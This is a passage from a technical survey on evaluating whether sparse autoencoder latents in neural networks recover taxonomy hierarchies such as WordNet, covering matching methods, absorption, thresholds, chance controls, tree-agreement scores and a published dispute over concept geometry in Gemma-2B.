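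One latent per concept was often too few, because dictionaries split concepts across latents. The solution was to match each concept to a small group of latents. The method picks the latent that fits the concept best, sets aside the examples that latent covers, and looks for another latent that fits the rest. It repeats this until the group's F1 score stops improving or the group reaches a size limit, usually three. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did in every type of dictionary tested.

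Matching a group of latents to one taxonomy entry can hide a missing level in the dictionary's hierarchy. Suppose the only birds in the data are owls and hawks, and the dictionary has a latent for each but none for birds in general. Together, the two latents fire on every bird and nothing else, so the pair matches "bird" perfectly even though there is no latent to place above them. A study of hierarchy therefore has to report single-latent matches as well.

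Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, matched each entry to the latent whose average activation on it exceeded that latent's average on every other entry at the same level by the largest margin. They used questions about 18 animals in six classes, such as mammal and insect, and a version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, that they had trained on the answers. When a question named an animal, the latent matched to that animal was the most active of the 18 candidates 60.7% of the time. When a question named a class, the matching latent was the most active of the six only 22.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random choice.

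The general entries thus had much poorer matches than the specific ones, though the size of the gap may not be typical. This dictionary was a baseline for the paper's own method, which trains latents on labelled animals. The dictionary spread the activation for each animal over the equivalent of about 645 latents, so any single latent is likely to be a poor match.

### Automatic descriptions

Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe them. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, GPT-4o receives the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and returns a description, the type of trigger and a score. The paper checks these judgements against human annotators'. To place a latent in a taxonomy, researchers would then look for the entry closest in meaning to its description.

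This method can describe latents that have no WordNet entry, such as one for closing brackets, which helps exclude them from the comparison. But it is still biased by its use of the strongest examples, and it adds a step in which meaning can shift. A description such as "horse" doesn't specify a WordNet sense. The language model also learned human categories from its training text, so it may give an unusual group of inputs the nearest familiar name, which would make the dictionary look more like WordNet than it is.

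A latent's description can score highly without describing a single concept. One of the top-scoring latents in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) has the description "legal terminology, prostaglandins, sociodemographic factors" and a perfect score of 1.0. The description may well be accurate, but no sensible WordNet entry covers all three topics.

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, propose a check that needs fewer judgements from a language model. For each latent, they compare the latents with similar descriptions to the latents that tend to fire on the same inputs. If the descriptions are good, the two sets should overlap. This check is limited as a test of matches to a taxonomy, because owls and barns may appear in the same texts without either being a kind of the other.

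### The effect of absorption

Absorption can lead every matching method to give a latent the same wrong entry, sometimes with a perfect score. Suppose an owl latent has absorbed "bird", so the bird latent fires only on hawks. The set of classes it fires on matches "hawk" with coverage 1. Its F1 score is 1 for "hawk" and only 0.67 for "bird". Its strongest examples are all hawks, so a language model would probably describe it as a hawk latent too.

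The entry for "bird" then has no good match, so the dictionary appears to lack the concept. If the dictionary also has a genuine hawk latent, two latents are candidates for the "hawk" entry. When researchers later compare whole trees, the links from "bird" to "owl" and "hawk" will be missing.

Absorption doesn't have to be complete for this to happen. Let the bird latent fire on all 100 photographs of hawks, on *x* of the 100 photographs of owls and on no fish. Its F1 scores are

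$$F_1(\text{bird}) = \frac{2(100 + x)}{300 + x}, \qquad F_1(\text{hawk}) = \frac{200}{200 + x}$$

The two F1 scores are equal when *x* is about 41. If the latent fires on 41 or fewer of the owls, its best match by F1 is "hawk". Its best score is 0.83 at *x* = 40 and 1 at *x* = 0, so the match looks better under complete absorption than under partial absorption.

A linear probe for "bird" can help reveal the error if it detects the owls on which the supposed hawk latent does not activate. Researchers can then check whether the owl latent's direction contains part of the "bird" direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for the latent specific to "short".

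### The firing threshold

All the methods that depend on whether a latent fires need a threshold. Imagine a latent with an average strength of 8 on hawks, 3 on owls, 0.5 on trout and 0 on sharks. Its entry changes with the threshold:

| Strength must exceed | Classes on which it fires | Matched entry | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hawk, owl, trout | Animal | 0.75 |
| 1 | Hawk, owl | Bird | 1 |
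| 5 | Hawk | Hawk | 1 |

Raising the threshold removes classes until only one is left, and coverage is then automatically 1. Choosing the threshold with the highest average coverage therefore tends to favour a dictionary that seems to contain only specific latents.

Coverage needs a second threshold that sets how many photographs of a class must activate the latent before the class counts. Olson and colleagues don't state either threshold. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so if one weak activation were enough, a few odd photographs could add several unrelated classes. This might explain some of the layer 24 latents that fired on many dissimilar classes.

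Klotz and colleagues count any strength above zero as firing, as does *SynthSAEBench*. This suits dictionaries that keep only the *k* largest strengths, since they set the rest to exactly zero. Other papers vary the threshold. *ProtSAE* (2025), which matches latents in a protein model to biological functions, tries eight thresholds between 0 and 0.8 for each concept and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) does much the same for each latent. Varying the threshold allows for latents that operate on different scales, but each extra threshold adds another chance of finding a good match by luck.

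Raising the threshold can also make absorption look worse. Grandien and colleagues found what they call soft absorption, in which a parent latent still fires alongside its child but weakens as the child strengthens. The imaginary latent's strength of 3 on owls could be an example. It counts as firing with a threshold of 0 but not with a threshold of 5. A threshold meant to remove noise may therefore remove a general latent's real activations on the inputs where its child fires.

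Researchers can report matches at several thresholds or use a measure that works without one, commonly the AUROC. This is the probability that a random member of an entry activates the latent more strongly than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for a latent that does no better than chance and 1 for one that separates members from non-members perfectly. The imaginary latent would have a high AUROC for "bird" if each photograph's activation were close to its class average, because both birds activate it more strongly than either fish.

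### Lucky matches and held-out examples

Matching always returns a best latent for a taxonomy entry, even when no latent fits the entry well. For example, Klotz and colleagues looked for latents that detect purple underparts, a rare attribute in their bird photographs. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the best-matching latents showed purple underparts.

A latent's best match will look better by chance when there are more entries to compare it with. Suppose a latent is unrelated to every entry but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to match any given one. If the entries are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% with ten entries, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. Taxonomy entries overlap, so the real figures would be lower, but the chance still grows with the number of entries. Small entries are especially risky because a few coincidences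 can produce a high F1 score. The paper on geometric annotations limits this risk by considering only annotations that at least ten proteins have.

The same happens when researchers start from an entry and search for the best latent. Klotz and colleagues measured the effect using untrained dictionaries with random weights. As these grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, their match scores rose steadily for both image models and both sets of labels. A larger dictionary can therefore seem to match human concepts better without having learned anything. To correct for this, they subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

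Statistical corrections address the same problem. *VFUSE* (2026) tested 12,288 latents from a protein-design model for a link with virulence. At the usual 5% significance level, about 614 would have passed by chance even if none had a real link. The paper instead used a procedure that keeps the expected share of false findings among the reported latents below 5%.

Held-out examples provide a more direct check. Researchers split the labelled inputs in two, choose each latent's entry and threshold using one part, and calculate the score on the other. Coincidences that produced a match in the first part are unlikely to recur in the second, so the score of a chance match should drop. The threshold has to stay fixed, because choosing it again on the second part would let coincidences there raise the score. Grandien and colleagues applied this principle to links between latents, evaluating the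 links on different images from those used to infer them.

To test whether a latent detects birds in general, researchers need kinds of bird that played no part in choosing it. New photographs of hawks only test whether it detects hawks reliably. In Guo and colleagues' results, the latents chosen for the six classes identified the right class 53.1% of the time on questions about the 18 original animals. This fell to 26.0% on questions about 24 new animals, including owls, which is not far above the 16.7% expected by chance. In a parallel test on facts about people, with relations such as "father" and "employer" in place of animals, the drop was only from 82.1% to 75.9%. Some of the chosen latents therefore did respond to a general category, but many of the animal ones had mainly responded to the particular examples used to choose them.

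Testing on held-out examples guards against chance matches, but not against a misleading pattern present in both parts of the data. Klotz and colleagues matched one latent to "sports ball", but the four photographs that activated it most strongly were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. New photographs would not expose the mistake if balls and tennis courts usually appeared together in those too. Held-out examples also don't reveal absorption, because a bird latent that fails to activate on the first set of owls will also fail to activate on the next.

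Carefully chosen contrasts can separate such patterns. In Tan, He and colleagues' *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents search 131,072 latents in one of Google's Gemma models for the one that best represents a concept. The agents write their own test texts, and the benchmark scores their choice on texts they haven't seen. These include near misses, such as English texts about Portuguese when the concept is text written in Portuguese. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, the best agent's latents scored 92.9, against 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. A latent that detects a concept well can still have a limited effect on what the model writes. When the benchmark added each latent's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards the concept, the best agent's latents scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts'.

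Klotz and colleagues made contrasting image pairs by editing photographs to change one thing, for example by removing an object or giving a bird a spotted breast. A latent correctly matched to the thing that changed should start or stop firing. For one common type of dictionary trained on the bird photographs, match scores kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but performance on the edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the additional matches in the larger dictionaries were probably latents that respond to things that accompany the labelled attribute rather than to the attribute itself.

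## Scoring the agreement between two hierarchies

After matching latents to taxonomy entries, researchers can compare the recovered hierarchy with the reference taxonomy link by link or group by group. The result depends heavily on the score they choose. To show how, this section compares the seven-entry animal tree with one imaginary recovered hierarchy:

```
animal
├── bird
│   └── owl
├── predator
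│   ├── hawk
│   └── shark
└── trout
```

Six of the hierarchy's seven latents match an entry in the reference; the predator latent does not. No latent matches the reference entry "fish". The hierarchy's agreement with the reference ranges from −0.34 to 0.93, depending on which score is used.

### Direct links and ancestor pairs

The simplest score compares parent-child links. If *H* is the set of links in the recovered hierarchy and *T* is the set in the taxonomy, then

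$$P = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H|}, \qquad R = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Precision (*P*) is the share of the hierarchy's links that are in the taxonomy, and recall (*R*) is the share of the taxonomy's links that the hierarchy recovers. F1 combines the two as it does for single latents. The two animal trees have six links each and share two, animal–bird and bird–owl, so the direct-edge precision, recall and F1 are all 2/6, or 0.33. Precision always equals recall when the two hierarchies have the same number of links, as *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction* (2018) points out.

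This score gives a latent credit only if it is directly below the right parent. "Trout" is below "animal" in both trees, but it gets no credit because the reference puts "fish" between them. Placing "trout" below "owl" would give the same score.

Ancestor-pair F1 penalizes such near misses less. It uses the same formulas but first pairs every entry with all its ancestors, as *Who Should Go First?* (2021) describes. The reference then has ten pairs and the recovered hierarchy has nine. They share six: "animal" paired with each of bird, owl, hawk, trout and shark, and "bird" paired with owl. Precision is 6/9, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.63.

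The direct-edge score isn't always the lower of the two, although *BoostTaxo* (2026) describes it as the stricter. In *SPARROW*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 arrange 1,000 categories from Google's product taxonomy by several methods. Two methods had almost the same direct-edge F1 (0.588 and 0.579) but very different ancestor-pair F1 (0.453 and 0.745). The first chose each category's parent independently of the rest of the tree.

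One wrong link near the top can greatly lower an ancestor score. If a bird latent with 59 species directly beneath it is attached to "vehicle" instead of "animal", only one direct link is wrong, but all 60 entries in that branch have wrong ancestors.

### Unmatched entries and the root

Researchers have to decide how to treat entries that appear in only one hierarchy. If they drop "predator" and "fish", the remaining six entries have seven ancestor pairs in the reference and six in the recovered hierarchy. All six are correct, and the only missing pair is hawk below "bird", so precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and F1 is 0.92.

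The direct-edge score also improves, from 0.33 to 0.80, because hawk, shark and trout all become children of "animal" once "predator" is gone. The hierarchy looks better because most of the disagreement involved the dropped entries. The recovered hierarchy groups hawks with sharks, the reference groups trout with sharks, and the deletion removes both groupings.

Counting the root also flatters the hierarchy. Five of the six correct pairs consist of "animal" and something below it, and these would be correct however the other entries were arranged. Without the root, the shared entries have two ancestor pairs in the reference, bird–owl and bird–hawk, and the recovered hierarchy has only the first. Precision is still 1, but recall falls to 1/2. The two choices together move the ancestor-pair F1 of the same hierarchy across most of its range:

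| Entries compared | Root counted | Root excluded |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Shared entries only | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A flat hierarchy, with no groups below the root, can score even higher. If the other six reference entries all sit directly under "animal", every ancestor pair is correct and six of the ten reference pairs are present, so F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the predator hierarchy.

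Excluding the root is less effective in WordNet, because almost all physical objects also share several very general ancestors just below "entity". Reporting ancestor pairs separately by the ancestor's depth helps readers see whether the agreement extends to more specific entries such as "bird".

Comparing only the shared entries is useful for checking whether the matched latents are in the right order, but the result needs to appear next to the number of entries dropped from each side.

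### Taxonomic precision and recall

Ancestor-pair scores give deep entries more weight. In WordNet, "dog" contributes fourteen pairs, while an entry three links below the root contributes about three. Researchers in ontology learning, the automatic construction of concept hierarchies from text, developed scores that give every entry equal weight.

Maedche and Staab (2002), in *Measuring Similarity between Ontologies*, take the set of an entry and all its ancestors and descendants in each hierarchy, then compare the two sets. For hawk, the sets are {hawk, bird, animal} in the reference hierarchy and {hawk, predator, animal} in the recovered one. They share two of their four distinct entries, so their overlap is 0.5.

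Dellschaft and Staab (2006), in *On How to Perform a Gold Standard Based Evaluation of Ontology Learning*, split this overlap into precision and recall. Let $N_H(c)$ and $N_T(c)$ be the surroundings of entry *c* in the recovered hierarchy and the taxonomy, this time leaving out *c* itself and any unmatched entries. If *S* is the set of shared entries, then

$$TP = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} \frac{|N_H(c) \cap N_T(c)|}{|N_H(c)|}, \qquad TR = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} \frac{|N_H(c) \cap N_T(c)|}{|N_T(c)|}$$

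In the example, taxonomic precision is 1. Recall is 1 for four of the six shared entries, 2/3 for "bird" (which has lost hawk) and 1/2 for "hawk" (which has lost bird), so the average is 0.86. The F1 of the two is 0.93, the predator hierarchy's highest score. Weighting entries equally doesn't solve the problem, because this version still drops unmatched entries and counts the root.

A common remedy is to combine the score with lexical recall, the share of the taxonomy's entries that the hierarchy contains. *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis* (2011) takes the harmonic mean of the two, as F1 does with precision and recall. In the example, lexical recall is 6/7 and the combined score is 0.89, only slightly lower than the original score. The penalty is small because lexical recall counts "fish" as one missing entry out of seven, even though its absence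 removes half of the reference's lower groups.

### Distances and joining points

Other scores measure whether entries close together in one hierarchy are also close together in the other. They usually compare leaves, here the four kinds of animal. The path distance between two leaves is the number of links on the shortest route between them. Another measure is the depth of their lowest common ancestor, the point where their branches join, with the root at depth 0.

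| Pair | Path in reference | Path in recovered | Joining depth in reference | Joining depth in recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, hawk | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trout, shark | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk, shark | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Owl, shark | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Owl, trout | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawk, trout | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For a rank correlation of path distances, researchers rank the pairs from closest to farthest in each hierarchy, giving tied pairs their average rank. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ as the two ranks of pair *i*, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ as their means, the score is

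$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the order is identical and negative if pairs that are close in one hierarchy tend to be far apart in the other. Here it is −0.34. It rises to 0.46 if the shared entries "animal" and "bird" are also included, mainly because general entries are near the top of both trees and so have short paths to many others. The choice of pairs can therefore change the sign of the score.

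Path distance also makes trout seem closer to owl than shark does in the recovered hierarchy, with three links instead of four. Both join owl only at the root, and trout's path is shorter only because it has no intermediate category above it.

Cophenetic correlation avoids this by comparing the points at which pairs of items join. Grandien and colleagues list it among the established measures for hierarchical clustering, in which an algorithm merges similar items step by step. The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which they first end up in the same cluster, and the score is the ordinary correlation between two sets of these distances. A taxonomy has no merging heights, but joining depth can be used instead. The correlation between the two depth columns in the table is −0.32.

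Both correlations measure how well the relative distances in the two hierarchies agree, and neither requires the intermediate latents to have names. But they are hard to interpret when many pairs are tied, as in any shallow tree. If a hierarchy is completely flat, all its distances are equal and the correlation is undefined. Both correlations are also unaffected by overall scale, so a tree that replaced each link in the reference with two would get a perfect score.

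### Leaf triplets

Biologists who compare evolutionary trees often look at three leaves at a time. In the reference tree, owl and hawk join below the point where either meets trout, so the tree resolves this triplet by grouping owl with hawk, apart from trout. A triplet is unresolved if all three leaves meet at the same point.

| Triplet | Closest pair in reference | Closest pair in recovered | Result |
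|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, hawk, trout | Owl, hawk | None | Unresolved |
| Owl, hawk, shark | Owl, hawk | Hawk, shark | Contradicted |
| Owl, trout, shark | Trout, shark | None | Unresolved |
| Hawk, trout, shark | Trout, shark | Hawk, shark | Contradicted |

The hierarchy contradicts two of the four triplets and leaves the other two unresolved. These counts describe it better than any of the scores above. The predator latent groups the animals differently from the reference, and where that latent has no bearing, the hierarchy doesn't group them at all.

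Bansal, Dong and Fernández-Baca (2009), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees*, turn these results into a single distance:

$$d = D + p\,(U_1 + U_2)$$

*D* is the number of contradicted triplets, $U_1$ is the number resolved only by the first tree, and $U_2$ is the number resolved only by the second. The weight *p*, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving a triplet unresolved. With *p* = 0 the distance in the example is 2 out of a possible 4, and with *p* = 1 it is 4. A biologist might choose a low *p* because a missing branching point often just means there was too little evidence to place it. For dictionaries, *p* = 0 would be a mistake, because a completely flat hierarchy contradicts nothing and would be at distance 0 from every taxonomy. Reporting the three counts is safer.

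Triplets don't depend on the names of the groups, so renaming "predator" to "fish" would leave every result in the table unchanged. This is useful for dictionaries because general entries tend to have the poorest matches, as Guo and colleagues' results on animal classes suggested. But triplets miss some correct links. Placing owl below "bird" earns no credit, because a group with one member doesn't separate any leaves.

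The number of triplets also grows quickly, to about 166 million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bansal and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing them all, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of leaves. Large groups still dominate the total, so ImageNet's many dog breeds would have a large influence on this score too.

### Experience from the SemEval tasks

Computational linguists faced these problems long before anyone compared sparse dictionaries with WordNet. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, twice asked teams to arrange lists of terms into taxonomies. Bordea, Buitelaar and colleagues (2015) describe the first of these tasks in *SemEval-2015 Task 17*. Six teams submitted 45 taxonomies of chemicals, equipment, food and science, which the organisers compared with WordNet and taxonomies from other sources.

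They used direct-edge scores and a measure of grouping, the cumulative Fowlkes–Mallows score, which Velardi, Faralli and Navigli (2013), in *OntoLearn Reloaded*, had adapted for taxonomies. It cuts both trees at the same depth *i*, treats each branch below the cut as a cluster, and compares the two sets of clusters:

$$B_i = \frac{n_{11}}{\sqrt{(n_{11} + n_{10})(n_{11} + n_{01})}}, \qquad B = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{i+1}{k} B_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{i+1}{k}}$$

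Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs of items that share a cluster in both trees, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are the numbers of pairs that share a cluster in only one, and *k* is the depth of the trees. Deeper cuts get more weight because $B_i$ gets close to 1 near the root whatever the trees look like.

The weights only partly solve this. With the four animals, the cut at the root puts them all in one cluster in both trees, so $B_0$ = 1. At the next cut, the reference pairs owl with hawk and trout with shark, while the predator hierarchy pairs hawk with shark, so $B_1$ = 0. The predator hierarchy still gets a cumulative score of 0.33, all of it from the root.

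The organisers also scored two simple baselines, and each did well on one measure and badly on the other. The first attached every term directly to the root. Its average direct-edge F1 was 0.02, but its Fowlkes–Mallows scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.42, higher than those of 24 of the 45 submitted taxonomies. The second linked terms by their spelling, for example by placing "network science" under "science". It had the second-best average direct-edge F1, 0.33, but its Fowlkes–Mallows scores were at most 0.01 because it left most terms in small disconnected pieces.

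The second task, reported by Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar (2016) in *SemEval-2016 Task 13*, had a similar outcome, with the two scores ranking different systems first. The spelling baseline had the highest average direct-edge F1 in English, 0.33, but a structure score of only 0.01. The submission with the best structure score, 0.40, had a direct-edge F1 of 0.22.

Human annotators also checked samples of links missing from the reference. For one system's food taxonomy, they accepted 81% of the sampled links that WordNet lacked, all of which the automatic score had counted as errors. They rejected links that were true but too general, such as one placing lemon directly under food rather than under fruit. Such a link is correct under ancestor-pair scoring but wrong under direct-edge scoring, so using both can identify it.

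### Hierarchies with irregular shapes

Real dictionaries seldom produce a neat tree with the same entries as the taxonomy, and the scores react differently to each kind of irregularity.

Missing levels are probably common, because absorption can leave a general entry without a matching latent. Its children then attach to a more distant ancestor, as they do when researchers remove a synset from WordNet. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a source of false direct links. Suppose a second recovered hierarchy matches the reference except that it lacks "fish", so "trout" and "shark" hang from "animal". The table compares this hierarchy with the predator hierarchy and with the flat one, in which every entry hangs from "animal".

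| Recovered hierarchy | Direct-edge F1 | Ancestor-pair F1 | Ancestor-pair F1 without root | Triplets agreeing / contradicted / unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
| "Fish" missing | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 2 / 0 / 2 |
| Flat | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 |

Direct-edge F1 doesn't distinguish the predator hierarchy from the flat one, and ancestor-pair F1 with the root included scores the flat one higher. The triplets distinguish all three hierarchies and show that the one without "fish" is incomplete but never conflicts with the reference.

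An extra level can lower a score as much as a missing one. In Velardi and colleagues' results, the learned taxonomy placed macaque under "short-tailed monkey", whereas WordNet puts it directly under "monkey". This counts as an error in a direct-edge score even if the extra category is sensible. Ancestor-pair recall is unaffected as long as "short-tailed monkey" is itself under "monkey", but precision falls.

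Direct-edge and ancestor-pair scores can handle multiple parents because they only need sets of pairs. If hawk were below both "bird" and "predator" in the recovered hierarchy, direct-edge F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.46 and ancestor-pair F1 from 0.63 to 0.70. But the triplet of hawk, owl and shark would no longer have a clear answer, because hawk would be grouped with owl under one parent and with shark under the other. Researchers using triplets would have to pick one parent for each latent or count such triplets separately.

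Redundant links need to be handled the same way in both hierarchies, because deleting them, as Grandien and colleagues do, can change the direct-edge score but not the ancestor pairs. Inferred hierarchies may also contain cycles. Two latents that nearly always fire together can each qualify as the other's parent, and at least one of those links must then be wrong. In the 2015 SemEval task, 18 of the 45 submissions had no cycles.

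Hierarchies also often have disconnected parts. Joining them under an artificial root and matching that root to the top of the taxonomy can inflate the score. If the predator hierarchy had no animal latent, it would consist of a bird part, a predator part and an isolated trout latent, with an ancestor-pair F1 of 0.15. Adding a root called "animal" would raise the F1 to 0.63 without any change to the dictionary. Only 20 of the 2015 SemEval submissions formed a single connected piece, and the organisers reported the number of pieces separately.

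Size affects precision and recall in opposite ways. *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis* notes that an almost empty hierarchy has a precision of 100% and a recall close to 0. Larger hierarchies have more chances to include a correct pair. The paper's own method built larger hierarchies than the clustering methods it was compared with, and on tourism terms its recall was 65%, against 32% for the best of them. Its lead in the combined score was 6.1 points when each method used its best setting, but only 0.7 points at a setting where the hierarchies were about the same size. On finance terms, the lead shrank much less, from 5.5 to 4.5 points, so size did not explain all of the method's advantage.

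A dictionary can have many more latents than the taxonomy has entries, and several latents may match the same entry. If three bird latents each link to an owl latent, the pair bird–owl should count once. Otherwise, repeats of an easy correct link could inflate the dictionary's precision.

### Which scores to report

No single number distinguishes an incomplete hierarchy from one that groups things differently, so an evaluation has to report several together, with four as a reasonable minimum.

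The first measure is how many latents and how many taxonomy entries have a match, since every later score depends on this. Peng and colleagues rely mainly on a measure of this kind, counting a feature as recovered if some latent detects it with an F1 above a set threshold. This avoids scoring a tree, but a dictionary could recover both "bird" and "owl" without any link between them.

Direct-edge precision and recall should come next, because they are the only scores here that test whether each latent has the right immediate parent. Ancestor-pair precision and recall should appear beside them, calculated over all entries but excluding the root. An ancestor score much higher than the direct-edge score probably means that levels are missing or extra, while a much lower one probably means that some branches are attached in the wrong place. Precision and recall are more informative than F1 alone,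 since a small accurate hierarchy and a large inaccurate one can have the same F1. Scores restricted to shared entries are a useful addition but should not replace the full scores.

The third part gives how many leaf triplets agree, how many are contradicted and how many are unresolved. These counts depend only on the matches for specific entries, so they are a check on the other scores when the matches for general entries are doubtful.

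Finally, readers need to know how many links and separate pieces each hierarchy has, whether it contains cycles, and how many latents have more than one parent. Without this information, they cannot tell whether a method scored well by producing a very small or very large hierarchy or by adding an artificial root.

Path-distance and cophenetic correlations are optional. They suit hierarchies built by clustering, where the merge heights are informative. For most trees of latents, triplets measure much the same thing and are easier to interpret.

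## Chance baselines and shuffled controls

An agreement score means little unless we know what score the same analysis would give if the model and the taxonomy were unrelated. Researchers usually estimate this with a shuffled control, in which they randomly reassign labels or vectors and rerun the analysis without other changes. The result can depend on what they shuffle. In a dispute over Park and colleagues' comparison of language models with WordNet, one shuffled control reproduced the main finding and another did not.

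### A right angle between parent and child

Park and colleagues estimated each synset's vector from its WordNet word list rather than with a sparse dictionary, so they had no latents to discover or match. The same problems also arise when researchers compare latents with a taxonomy.

They worked with Google's Gemma-2B, which represents each point in a text by a context vector ℓ of 2,048 numbers. Each of the roughly 256,000 words and word pieces in its vocabulary has an output vector *g* of the same length. The model compares the two to predict the next word. For any two words $y_1$ and $y_0$,

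$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \ell \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Park and colleagues first whitened the output vectors, which means that they subtracted the average vector and rescaled the rest to vary equally in every direction. They then applied a form of linear discriminant analysis. For a synset *w* whose words have mean vector $m_w$ and covariance matrix $C_w$, the concept vector is

$$v_w = (u_w \cdot m_w)\,u_w, \qquad u_w = \frac{C_w^{+} m_w}{\lVert C_w^{+} m_w \rVert}$$

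where $C_w^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $C_w$. The direction $u_w$ is one along which the synset's words all have about the same value, well away from the zero expected of an unrelated word.

Each vector was estimated from 70% of the synset's words and tested on the other 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Shuffling the output vectors among the words lowered the held-out members' average to about 0 as well. This is good evidence that the words under a typical synset share a direction.

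The disputed result concerns how these directions relate to each other. Park and colleagues reasoned that moving the context vector along the "animal" direction should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. From this they derived that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between its child's vector and its own:

$$v_{parent} \cdot (v_{child} - v_{parent}) = 0$$

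In Gemma-2B, the cosine of this angle was close to 0, as predicted, for WordNet's nouns. Results were similar for verbs and for a second model, Llama-3-8B. The right angle disappeared when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

They also added the contrast between two parent categories to the context vector and measured how the log-odds changed for pairs of words. The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation across word pairs in brackets.

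| Contrast added | Change for words in the two parent categories | Child categories compared | Change for words in the two child categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 (1.17) | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 (1.22) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 (1.11) | Crystal to food | 0.38 (1.54) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | Athlete to player | −0.15 (1.14) |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is almost zero, but a shift of one standard deviation still changes the odds for a particular pair more than threefold.

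The table follows from the output vectors alone. By the first equation, adding a vector *v* to the context changes the log-odds by $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$. As Park and colleagues point out, this change doesn't depend on the context, so anyone could calculate the table without giving the model any text. The table describes the last step of the computation and does not test whether earlier layers use "animal" or "mammal" to reach a prediction. The researchers used the full word lists here, so the table also includes words that determined the directions.

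### The objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they should not. They ran Park and colleagues' code on emotions, expecting joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the plots suggested a right angle. They also tried nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated things, and random output vectors like those of an untrained model. Both produced much the same results as the animal categories.

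Their explanation begins with the fact that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.022 for Gemma-2B. Whitening brings the word vectors closer to perpendicular.

They illustrate the problem with invented categories. Suppose that a "blegg" is any of three words whose vectors *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular and have length 1. Each word is also the only member of its own subcategory, and the subcategory for *a* is "lant". If the vector for "blegg" is the mean of its members, *p* = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, then

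$$p \cdot (a - p) = \frac{a+b+c}{3} \cdot \frac{2a-b-c}{3} = \frac{2-1-1}{9} = 0$$

The right angle is exact, even though the categories are meaningless. The critics' write-up uses the sum *s* = *a* + *b* + *c* for "blegg" instead of the mean, so the right angle is lost: *s* · (*a* − *s*) = 1 − 3 = −2. This slip doesn't undermine the argument, because the mean fits Park and colleagues' definition, which requires each member's dot product with the concept vector to equal that vector's squared length. Both values are 1/3 for the mean, but they are 1 and 3 for the sum.

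The same invented words reproduce the pattern in the intervention table. If "rube" is a second category with words *d*, *e* and *f*, adding the contrast from rube to blegg, (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 − (*d* + *e* + *f*)/3, raises the log-odds of *a* over *d* by 2/3 and leaves those of *b* over *a* unchanged.

High dimensionality is only part of the explanation. If *p* and *c* are unrelated perpendicular vectors of length 1, then *p* · (*c* − *p*) = −1, and the cosine is −0.71 rather than 0, as it would be for a right angle. The test requires *p* · *c* to equal *p* · *p*. Lant and blegg meet this condition because the word used to estimate "lant" is also one of the words used to estimate "blegg". This overlap between a child's examples and its parent's is called set inclusion.

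### The reply

Park and colleagues agreed that their first experiments had too few baselines and added several, but they disputed the emotions result because the critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When they estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, so this pair did not show the right angle that the theory predicts for a parent and child.

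One baseline replaces each synset's parent with a randomly chosen synset. The cosines were then far from 0, which rules out the simplest objection, that any two concepts would pass the test. But this control is weak, because the test compares the parent vector with the difference between the child and parent vectors. A random parent is part of that difference too, so the cosine would be far from 0 even if the child and parent vectors were perpendicular.

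Shuffling the output vectors was a harder test. It kept WordNet's lists but gave each word another word's vector, so that the list for "mammal" might effectively contain "sandwich" and "running". The right angle remained. Set inclusion explains why. Suppose that a parent has *N* words, that *n* of them also belong to the child, and that all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length *d*. If *p* and *c* are the means of the two lists, then

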